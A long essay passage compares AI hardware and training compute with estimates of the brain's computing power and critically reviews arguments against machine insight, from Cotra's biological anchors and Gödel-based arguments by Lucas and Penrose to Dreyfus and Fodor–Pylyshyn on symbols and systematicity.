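The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips accounted for most of the difference, supplying about half of the arithmetic but almost three-quarters of the capacity to run agents. The capacity estimate assumes ideal conditions. When Epoch ran the language model Kimi K3 on one Blackwell chip, the GB300, the chip handled about half the predicted load. Epoch expects growth to slow, because the step from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity by eight and the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2.

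Counting agents instead of brains avoids the dispute over the brain's FLOP/s. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They think such agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States, but they don't assume that an hour of an agent's work is as good as an hour of a person's.

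### A human upbringing against a training run

We can also compare the total computation that brains and models use to learn. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in about 32 years (10^9 seconds). The lower and upper estimates of its speed, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, give totals of 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train, somewhat less than the middle figure. Google's PaLM passed that figure in 2022 with about 2.5×10^24. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10^26.

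Companies usually keep these totals secret, and outsiders have tended to guess too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Because Kaplan said "most", some models may have used more, and a reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's biggest models did.

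A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much computation as 10,000 human upbringings at the lowest estimate of the brain's speed, 100 at the middle estimate and one at the highest. The best models were therefore trained with about as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up, and probably much more.

Several differences complicate the comparison between machine and human computing power. Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so it does not start as a blank network. The brain also spends much of its computation on seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies, while each person has to grow up separately.

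### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for evolution in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and based several answers, or anchors, on biology:

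- **Lifetime:** the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP.
- **Evolution:** the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since neurons first appeared, about 10^41 FLOP.
- **Neural network:** the cost of training a network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra extrapolated from existing networks to find how much data it would need, and the totals start at around 10^30 FLOP.
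- **Genome:** a similar calculation for a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

She gave most weight to the neural network anchors, 10% to the evolution anchor and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She then lowered the computation requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, and projected how much computation developers could afford, to find the year when they could afford enough. Her median estimate was around 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

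Her projection of spending and prices held up well. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, which at her assumed prices would buy about 4×10^26 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP, though it may have cost less than $1 billion.

The lifetime anchor fared worse. Developers passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution followed, so that amount of compute was not enough with the methods of the time. Cotra seems to have been right to give this anchor little weight.

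She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which now looks much too cautious. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests of AI on a common scale and compared how much computation older and newer models needed to reach the same level. They estimated that the computation needed fell by a factor of six each year.

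At Cotra's rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be worth about 5×10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2020. At Ho's rate it would be worth about 5×10^30, already at the lower end of the neural network anchors. The second figure extrapolates far from Ho's estimate, since no one in 2020 could have tested whether that year's methods would keep working at 10^30 FLOP. Still, it suggests that progress since 2020 has come closer to Cotra's favoured anchors than the raw training totals imply.

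Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected this approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He wrote that one could just as well predict that AI will arrive when computers draw 20 watts, as the brain does. The anchors lend his argument some support because they span 17 powers of ten. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the weight given to each anchor, which biology doesn't determine.

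### Hardware is not software

The usual objection to these comparisons is Turing's, that the main problem is programming. Moravec replied in 1998 that AI performance had tended to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. If he was right, the programming would improve as the hardware did.

Recent evidence supports the objection more than it supports Moravec. A language model's pretraining loss is its error at predicting text during the first stage of training. Kaplan compared this loss with a general capability score, and the Chinese news site IT之家 reports the results in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored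 only 137.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own figures: pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the gains in that time came from later training and from reasoning models.

The gains still needed hardware. Reinforcement learning takes computation, and a reasoning model uses more of it for each answer. Researchers also need chips to find better methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the competition for chips inside OpenAI, which had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP might have occupied half of them for three months, leaving fewer for experiments and answering users. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

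Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He adds that AI is starting to do more of the algorithm research, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs stay the same size.

The objection therefore defeats the argument that enough FLOP/s alone will produce intelligence. It is weaker support for the claim that machines will never match people, because software has also been improving, by Ho's estimate much faster than chips. But Ho measured performance on tests, which need not require insight in any of its six senses, so a program that reaches the same score with a sixth of the computation is more efficient but might have gained no insight.

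### Energy and experience

If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that AI hardware gets about 10^12 after accounting for cooling, data traffic and idle time. The brain would then be about 50 times as efficient as the hardware. It would be about 5,000 times as efficient if it performs 10^17 FLOP/s, but only half as efficient at 10^13 FLOP/s. The familiar claim that brains use less energy per operation than chips therefore depends on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's FLOP/s as the claim about speed.

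We can compare the energy that brains and machines use to learn without estimating the brain's speed in FLOP/s. Over 10^9 seconds, a brain uses 2×10^10 joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at 10^12 FLOP per joule uses 10^14 joules, or 28 million kilowatt-hours, which is 5,000 times as much.

The comparison changes once the model is in use. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a single chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in 10 seconds. A 1,000-watt oven uses 10,000 joules in that time, which is what a brain uses in about eight minutes. A query that saves someone ten minutes of thought may therefore use less energy than the thinking would have, though a long task for an agent can involve many queries.

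People have a clearer lead over AI in learning from small amounts of language. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

Children also learn by looking, touching and moving. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that counting this sensory input reverses the comparison with language models. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second, for a total of roughly 10^15 bytes. The text used to train a large language model comes to about 2×10^13 bytes, roughly one-fiftieth as much.

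That figure probably overstates how much children learn from sight, since one moment's view is much like the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason. Evolution cannot have written the missing knowledge directly into the genome, which holds less than 10^9 bytes, far too few to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses, but it may have supplied a good starting structure and a better way of learning.

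Training a language model takes far more words than a child encounters growing up. This is the only comparison in the hardware debate that bears directly on a kind of insight, abstracting from few examples. It does not measure how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new rule, and a model that required a lot of training text might still need only a few.

### What could slow the growth

Any slowdown would limit the number of machines and the size of the next models, but machines would still match the computing power of a single brain.

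Electricity is the most visible constraint on the growth of computing power. AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Business Today, as much as New York State uses at its peak. The chips used 11.8 gigawatts of that, and the rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 1.34-fold a year. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its demand for electricity will almost double each year. After four years it would exceed 400 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity use of the United States. Growth at the present rate can't last much beyond the end of the decade unless chip efficiency improves much faster.

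For now, manufacturing limits the supply of AI chips. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, as the bottleneck in production. Export controls also keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Heffernan's article on sanctions cites an estimate that 26% of the chips made with the leading Chinese factory's 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

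Computing power is also expensive. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the total a year earlier. All except Microsoft now invest more cash than their operations bring in, so they increasingly depend on outside money. Revenue from AI has more than kept pace so far, which makes it easier to find lenders.

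Weak demand could also end the boom. Shiller (*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 2026) expects the number of AI systems with minds of their own to be limited more by people's interest in them and comfort with them than by computing power. So far, there is little sign of weak demand for AI in general. Sevilla (*Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

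## Arguments from Gödel's theorem

Several philosophers and mathematicians have used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that people have insights no possible program could have. If they are right, faster chips and better training cannot supply those insights. Theirs is the only argument that anyone has offered as a proof that no computer can match human insight. "Insight" here has the logical sense of seeing a truth that fixed rules cannot prove, as the bystander did with the clerk's manual.

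### What Gödel proved

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its opposite. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some sentences about whole numbers. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a short set of axioms for adding, multiplying and reasoning from each number to the next. The theorem also applies to far stronger systems, including those that cover nearly all of modern mathematics.

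Gödel used arithmetic to describe proofs, and so built a sentence that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. Every formula and every proof gets a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Because checking a proof is mechanical, whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another is a question about whole numbers, which the system can express in its own language. The next step is a template with a blank, "There is no proof of the sentence you get by filling template ___ with its own number." The template also has a code number, say 5,000, and putting that in the blank gives "There is no proof of the sentence you get by filling template 5,000 with its own number." Filling template 5,000 with its own number produces this same sentence, so the sentence, called the Gödel sentence or G, is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

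Suppose the system did have a proof of G. Checking that proof is simple arithmetic, so the system could also prove that the proof exists, which is the opposite of G. It would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and so G is true. (Showing that the system can't disprove G takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. The logician Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

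Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But the system can prove that *if* it is consistent, G is true, as the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. So a machine can follow Gödel's reasoning as well as a person can, until someone has to declare the system consistent.

A stronger formal system can often prove the Gödel sentence of a weaker one. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, describes a series of such systems. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a system that also has axioms about sets of numbers can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That system has its own Gödel sentence, which the next system can prove, and the series never ends.

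### Lucas's argument

The philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned what Turing had called the mathematical objection into a full argument against the view that minds are machines:

1. A machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
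3. A person can see that this Gödel sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine can do everything a human mind can.

Turing had answered that people make mistakes too, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them at once. Lucas replied that the dispute is about whether minds and machines are the same, and one difference is enough to show that they aren't. He compared it to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, has to name one definite machine, and Lucas then finds its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine's axioms, the new machine has a new Gödel sentence. A routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because the routine is itself a rule, so the enlarged system also has a Gödel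 sentence. Lucas is right about all of this, provided he can always tell that the Gödel sentence is true.

The first step can apply to a neural network, even though a network is nothing like a list of axioms. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that for any program that accepts certain sentences as true, some system of axioms and rules yields the same sentences and their logical consequences. The rules may be as complicated as the network itself. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex construction might "begin to have a mind of its own", and said that he would then no longer call it a machine. This leaves room for an artificial mind, but not for one that runs as a program on an ordinary computer, because each step of even the most complex program follows from its code, its data and perhaps some random numbers.

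Programs that can withdraw a proof are more of a problem for Lucas. Mathematicians sometimes do this, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, notes that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that can. Lucas had considered a machine that adopts axioms provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He argued that it would still follow definite rules and so would still have a Gödel sentence. But the theorem concerns a fixed list of theorems. If a program may retract anything it has asserted, there may be no mechanical way to list the assertions it will never retract.

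The second step assumes that the machine is consistent. Putnam once suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that our contradictions are more like occasional malfunctions than a policy. We try to remove them when we notice them, and we won't assert just anything. That seems a fair description of mathematicians. Chalmers rejects Lucas's argument but doesn't want to rely on human inconsistency to do so, because it would be odd if our ability to see that Gödel sentences are true depended on faulty reasoning.

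### Seeing that a system is consistent

The argument fails at the third step, the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel showed that the sentence is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To know something the machine can't prove, the person has to know that the machine's system is consistent.

Nearly everyone is confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but there is no reason to expect the same confidence about a system that matches everything a mathematician can prove. Putnam imagines the program for such a system printed out as a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Mathematicians might know that every rule they consciously rely on is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, and the program might generate exactly those rules. Yet a reader of the volume might have no way of telling that the program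 generates only those rules.

Even when a list of axioms is short, we may not be able to tell whether it is consistent. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If the hypothesis were false, one could verify a counterexample in Peano arithmetic, so the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could tell whether the system was consistent.

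Lucas might reply that an ideal mathematician with unlimited time would eventually have settled the question. But his game requires this mathematician to judge the consistency of every system a mechanist might name. Koellner points out that no program can do this, so Lucas would be assuming his own conclusion, that the mathematician's mind is not a program.

Lucas defends his argument by saying that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, and that people can step outside it and argue informally. He adds that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all. Both points are reasonable, but they support a different statement from the one he needs. Putnam accuses Lucas of confusing the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the enormously complicated statement about numbers that results from applying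 Gödel's theorem to a complete formal description of those methods. Similarly, a woman may be sure that her own blood is healthy without knowing whether an unlabelled sample is healthy, even if the sample is hers.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas*, thought the argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's well-known counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. So if he is consistent, he can't assert it, which makes it true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. Nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. So if someone outside a system can state a truth that the system can't, that alone doesn't show that the two differ in kind.

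Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who took up Lucas's argument, calls it a travesty to put his own argument in terms of such sentences. In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) objects that they resemble the paradox "This sentence is false" and that he is talking about mathematical understanding in general, not any one person. He has a point about the form, since a Gödel sentence is a statement about numbers and Whiteley's is not. But Whiteley needs the comparison only to show that an outsider can have an advantage just from being outside.

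### Penrose's case against hidden rules

Penrose's first version of the argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), tries to rule out the possibility that mathematicians use an algorithm (a fixed computational procedure) too obscure for them to understand. He argued that mathematicians don't follow obscure rules but reduce each step of a proof to something they can see is right. If they worked by an algorithm, they should therefore be able to understand it and know it to be sound, and they could then see that its Gödel sentence is true. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he carefully stated the conclusion that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

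Most of Penrose's critics accept his claim that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm to establish mathematical truth. If we could be certain that a procedure was sound, we could also be certain of its Gödel sentence, so the procedure would not cover everything we know. The dispute is over the word "knowably". Mathematicians can check every step of a written proof without knowing what their neurons do when they find a step obvious, and an algorithm in those neurons might be far too complicated to check.

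One of Penrose's two replies is about evolution. An algorithm that covered all human mathematics would have to deal correctly with questions beyond standard set theory, and such questions were of no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection is more likely to have favoured a general capacity to understand. That seems plausible, but it helps his case only if this capacity is not computational, which is what he set out to prove.

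In his other reply, Penrose anticipates today's learned systems. He argues that even if nobody could read the program inside a mathematical robot, its builders would know the procedures that trained it and could work out the corresponding formal system from those. He is right in the sense that a developer can print out every line of a model's training code and every one of its weights. But the developer can do this without understanding the program well enough to be certain that it never leads to a falsehood. Putnam found that Penrose had discussed programs simple enough to understand fully and programs too long to write down, but had overlooked those in between, which include large neural networks.

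### What does follow

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems in arithmetic that no human proof can settle, or both.

Suppose some machine proves exactly what an ideal human mind can prove. If the ideal mind proves only truths, then the machine does too. Its system is therefore consistent, and there is a truth it can't prove. The ideal mind can't prove that truth either, and it can't disprove it, because it never proves anything false. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and hoped that someone would eventually prove it, but he did not think he had done so.

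He also identified the flaw in Lucas's argument ten years before Lucas published it. He said that a machine might match the human mind exactly, but that we could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in an influential 1967 criticism of Lucas.

Koellner makes this precise with a set of axioms about proof, truth and an ideal mind. The axioms assume that this mind knows every truth of pure logic, although most are too long for anyone to read. It also draws every consequence of what it knows, is never wrong, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem of this system. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson worked out what the same axioms imply about three claims a mechanist might make.

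| Claim | Do the axioms allow it? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The ideal mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind knows to do this | No (Reinhardt) |

The difference is like that between knowing that some ticket will win a lottery and knowing which ticket will win. Lucas needs to refute the claim in the top row, but his reasoning refutes only the one in the bottom row. Even these generous axioms are compatible with the mind's being a machine, so any proof that it isn't one will need further assumptions. This compatibility doesn't show that the mind is a machine.

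Feferman's criticism of Penrose is useful because he shares Penrose's conclusion. He finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view. He lists technical slips in *Shadows of the Mind*, such as confusing consistency with a stronger condition, but thinks correcting them wouldn't change the strength of Penrose's case. He doubts the computational model because mathematicians don't search mechanically through all possible proofs. They find proofs by rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, and can check them mechanically only afterwards. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on insight in this sense of finding new ideas, because it concerns which proofs exist, not how people find them.

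### Penrose's second argument

Towards the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose offers a different argument, which most reviewers missed. Its great advantage is that nobody has to inspect a telephone book of code and pronounce it sound. In outline:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians. For short, "I am F".
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, then F is sound. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F+. On the same supposition, F+ is sound too.
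3. The Gödel sentence of F+ is therefore true, and F+ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F+ contains.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. Nor, by the same reasoning, am I any other formal system.

Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's and posed a much greater challenge to supporters of AI. He eventually traced the problem to the assumption that I know my own methods to be sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine. Take the sentence S: "I do not believe S," where believing something means being certain of it. If I believed S, I would know that I believed it and therefore that S was false, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe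 S. But that conclusion is S, so I now believe S, which is a contradiction. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but we can't be certain of it.

Penrose replied that the paradox goes away if we limit the beliefs to one kind of mathematical sentence, those stating that a given computation will never stop. This restriction excludes "I do not believe S" but still allows Gödel sentences, which can take this form. He describes an imaginary being that asserts all the true sentences of this kind and no false ones, and that could trust its own assertions without contradiction.

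The reply blocks the paradox as Chalmers stated it, but Penrose's own argument may not survive the restriction. His argument also depends on reasoning about whether "I am F" and whether what F proves is true, and these aren't statements about computations that never stop. Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes his premises inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or require further assumptions.

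Two later studies tried to formalize Penrose's argument. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system with a notion of truth that can apply to sentences about truth. Penrose's argument is invalid in this system, which can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, showed that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. Stern found one theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but judged the result implausible because it exploits a pathological feature of that theory. Some future account of truth and proof might do better, as Gödel hoped, but so far nobody has produced a version whose premises are both consistent and acceptable to someone who doesn't already agree with the conclusion.

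### Why Penrose turned to quantum physics

Penrose thinks minds are part of nature. If mathematicians do something that no computer can do, he reasons, then their brains must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. No number of FLOP/s would then be enough to do what a brain does. Carlsmith set such theories aside before making his estimates.

Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate it, though often very slowly. Penrose looked instead at a gap in the theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but anyone who measures it finds only one. Physicists disagree about when and how this change happens. Penrose proposes that gravity makes large superpositions unstable, so that they collapse without any measurement, and that no computation could predict which state results. With the anaesthetist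 Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and that each collapse adjusts the strength of many synapses at once.

The main physical objection is decoherence. Contact with the surroundings destroys the relations between the parts of a superposition, and the inside of a neuron is warm, wet and crowded. The physicist Stanley Klein asked how microtubules could preserve a superposition, and how it could spread across a synapse to the next neuron. Penrose agreed that this was a fundamental problem for the proposal and that "more understanding is needed".

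Penrose acknowledges that Gödel's method also works against imaginary machines more powerful than any computer, such as one that can always tell whether a computer program will ever stop. The physics he is looking for would therefore have to go beyond those machines too, and he admits that this leads into "very nebulous areas". An argument that excludes so many precise theories of the brain seems to have little to do with computers in particular. Penrose has separate reasons from physics for wanting a new theory of quantum collapse, but without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to think that mathematical insight depends on one.

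### What machine-found proofs can show

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but no number of such successes refutes Lucas or Penrose. Their argument is about what a machine could never prove, and a machine can solve any number of famous problems and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many ways, and wrote that engineers could build one to imitate any *particular* piece of intelligent behaviour, though not all of them together.

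Lucas's argument doesn't identify any problem that machines will fail to solve. Each consistent system fails to prove some truths, but another system can prove any one of them by including it as an axiom. A machine that uses set theory, for example, can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic. The Gödel sentence for a large AI system would encode the entire program, and no person could read it, let alone see that it was true. An AI system's failure to settle a well-known conjecture therefore doesn't support Lucas's argument.

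Penrose made some predictions that experience can test. He expected that a computer without genuine understanding would usually give itself away if questioned closely enough. This is hard to refute, because a questioner can always ask for more time. He also wrote a dialogue in which a robot mathematician discusses Gödel's theorem with its maker, and said he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage such easy, intelligent-sounding conversation. Language models now do so routinely. Penrose was wrong because he assumed that fluent conversation requires understanding, but that assumption is not part of Gödel's theorem.

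## Theoretical arguments about symbols, rules and learned networks

Lucas and Penrose argued that no program could match human insight. Most other theoretical arguments against machine insight apply either to programs that follow hand-written rules or to networks trained on data. Critics of rule-based programs say that rules can't capture the skill and judgement people gain from experience, while critics of trained networks say that experience without rules never produces abstract thought.

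### The claim that symbols are enough

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1976), two founders of AI research, made the boldest claim for symbolic systems in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture accepting the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The claim concerns what they called a physical symbol system. This is a machine that can join physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions.

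An expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to affect the thing or to behave in ways that depend on the thing. In a navigation program, "Elm Street" designates a real street, because the program plans a different route when the street closes. An expression can also designate a process, such as "find another route". The system can interpret such an expression if it can carry out the process.

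Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show general intelligence, with the same scope as a person's. That would include whatever insight people have. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

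Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. They compared this hypothesis to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and said that it could be false. In their view, each new program was an experiment. But a failed program can't refute the claim that symbols are sufficient, because someone may organise the symbols better next time. The claim that symbols are necessary is easier to test, since a generally intelligent machine without symbols would refute it.

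It is hard to decide what counts as a symbol. Every digital computer stores 0s and 1s. If those are symbols, the hypothesis is only that intelligence can run on a digital computer. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* attributes this much weaker claim to David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau. The later disputes are about the stronger version, in which symbols stand for things like streets and people, and the program has explicit rules for combining them.

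### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus attacked this programme in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), before Newell and Simon named it. He argued that much of human intelligence doesn't consist of following rules, so nobody can write it down as rules for a machine.

Part of his case is about skill. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed because an instructor said so, while an experienced driver responds to the engine and the slope and usually can't say how. A programmer who asks the experienced driver for rules will probably get the learner's rules back. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 1970s medical program with this problem. Researchers asked doctors how they spotted bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left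 out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

Dreyfus also raises the problem of relevance. A rule applies only in some situations, so a program needs a second rule to recognise them, a third to recognise when the second applies, and so on. Adding facts makes this worse, because the program must still find the one that matters. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review in The New Atlantis, lists facts its author knows about his coffee mug. It would break if he dropped it from the window but not onto the carpet, it weighs less than Saturn, and it played no part in the French Revolution. When a draught blows in, the only relevant fact is that the mug can hold down his papers.

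The best-known attempt to prove this pessimism wrong began in 1984, when the computer scientist Doug Lenat started writing down common sense for a program called Cyc. Cyc now holds more than 25 million axioms, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Other projects have used it, but it has never shown anything like a person's common sense. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Nature, which first published the article, that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea" because its rules have so many exceptions. Cyc's record supports Dreyfus, but it doesn't prove that no list of axioms could succeed.

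Dreyfus's argument is therefore strong against attempts to capture one kind of insight, judging what matters, in hand-written rules. It is much weaker against learned systems. Their developers don't have to state what makes a fact relevant, because training adjusts the weights using millions of cases in which people have already picked out the relevant facts. Dreyfus objected to rules about things like infections, gears and mugs, not to the rules for multiplying and adding numbers that a computer follows when it runs a neural network.

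He was more sympathetic to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. On this separate argument, the quality of a machine's judgement depends on what it has experienced, which leaves open how much a network can learn from text, pictures or robots.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

Neural networks became popular again in the 1980s under the name connectionism, and critics soon raised the opposite objection. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) began with the observation that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity.

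A traveller can memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" from a phrase book and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, because they build sentences from reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic in the same way, and that the best explanation is that thoughts also have parts, which the mind combines by rules. They expected animal thought to be systematic as well, since it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

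Some networks of the time had no such parts. One scheme used a unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one who is loved". Neither was connected to the unit for "John as the one who is loved", so the network could learn to represent "John loves the girl" and still be unable to represent "the girl loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic if it imitated a symbolic system. The abstract of *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for anyone who offers networks as a theory of the mind. The theory fails if networks can't explain systematic thought, but if they explain it by building sentence-like structures, the theory describes the hardware rather than offering an alternative to the symbolic theory.

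Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, looked for a way between the two. In his scheme a network represents the structure of a sentence without storing the parts separately. Here is a much simplified version. Let the numbers (1, 2) stand for John and (3, 1) for the girl. To store "John loves the girl", the network keeps two things:

- the sum of the two pairs, which is (4, 3)
- the lover minus the loved, which is (−2, 1)

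For "the girl loves John" the sum is the same, but the difference is (2, −1). Adding the sum to the difference and halving the result gives the lover. This is (1, 2), John, for the first sentence and (3, 1), the girl, for the second. None of the stored numbers represents John alone, yet the network can recover who loves whom, and the method works for any two people.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts which aren't separately present can't help produce the next thought. They also said that nothing requires a network to use this scheme instead of an unsystematic one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed answers, and says it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

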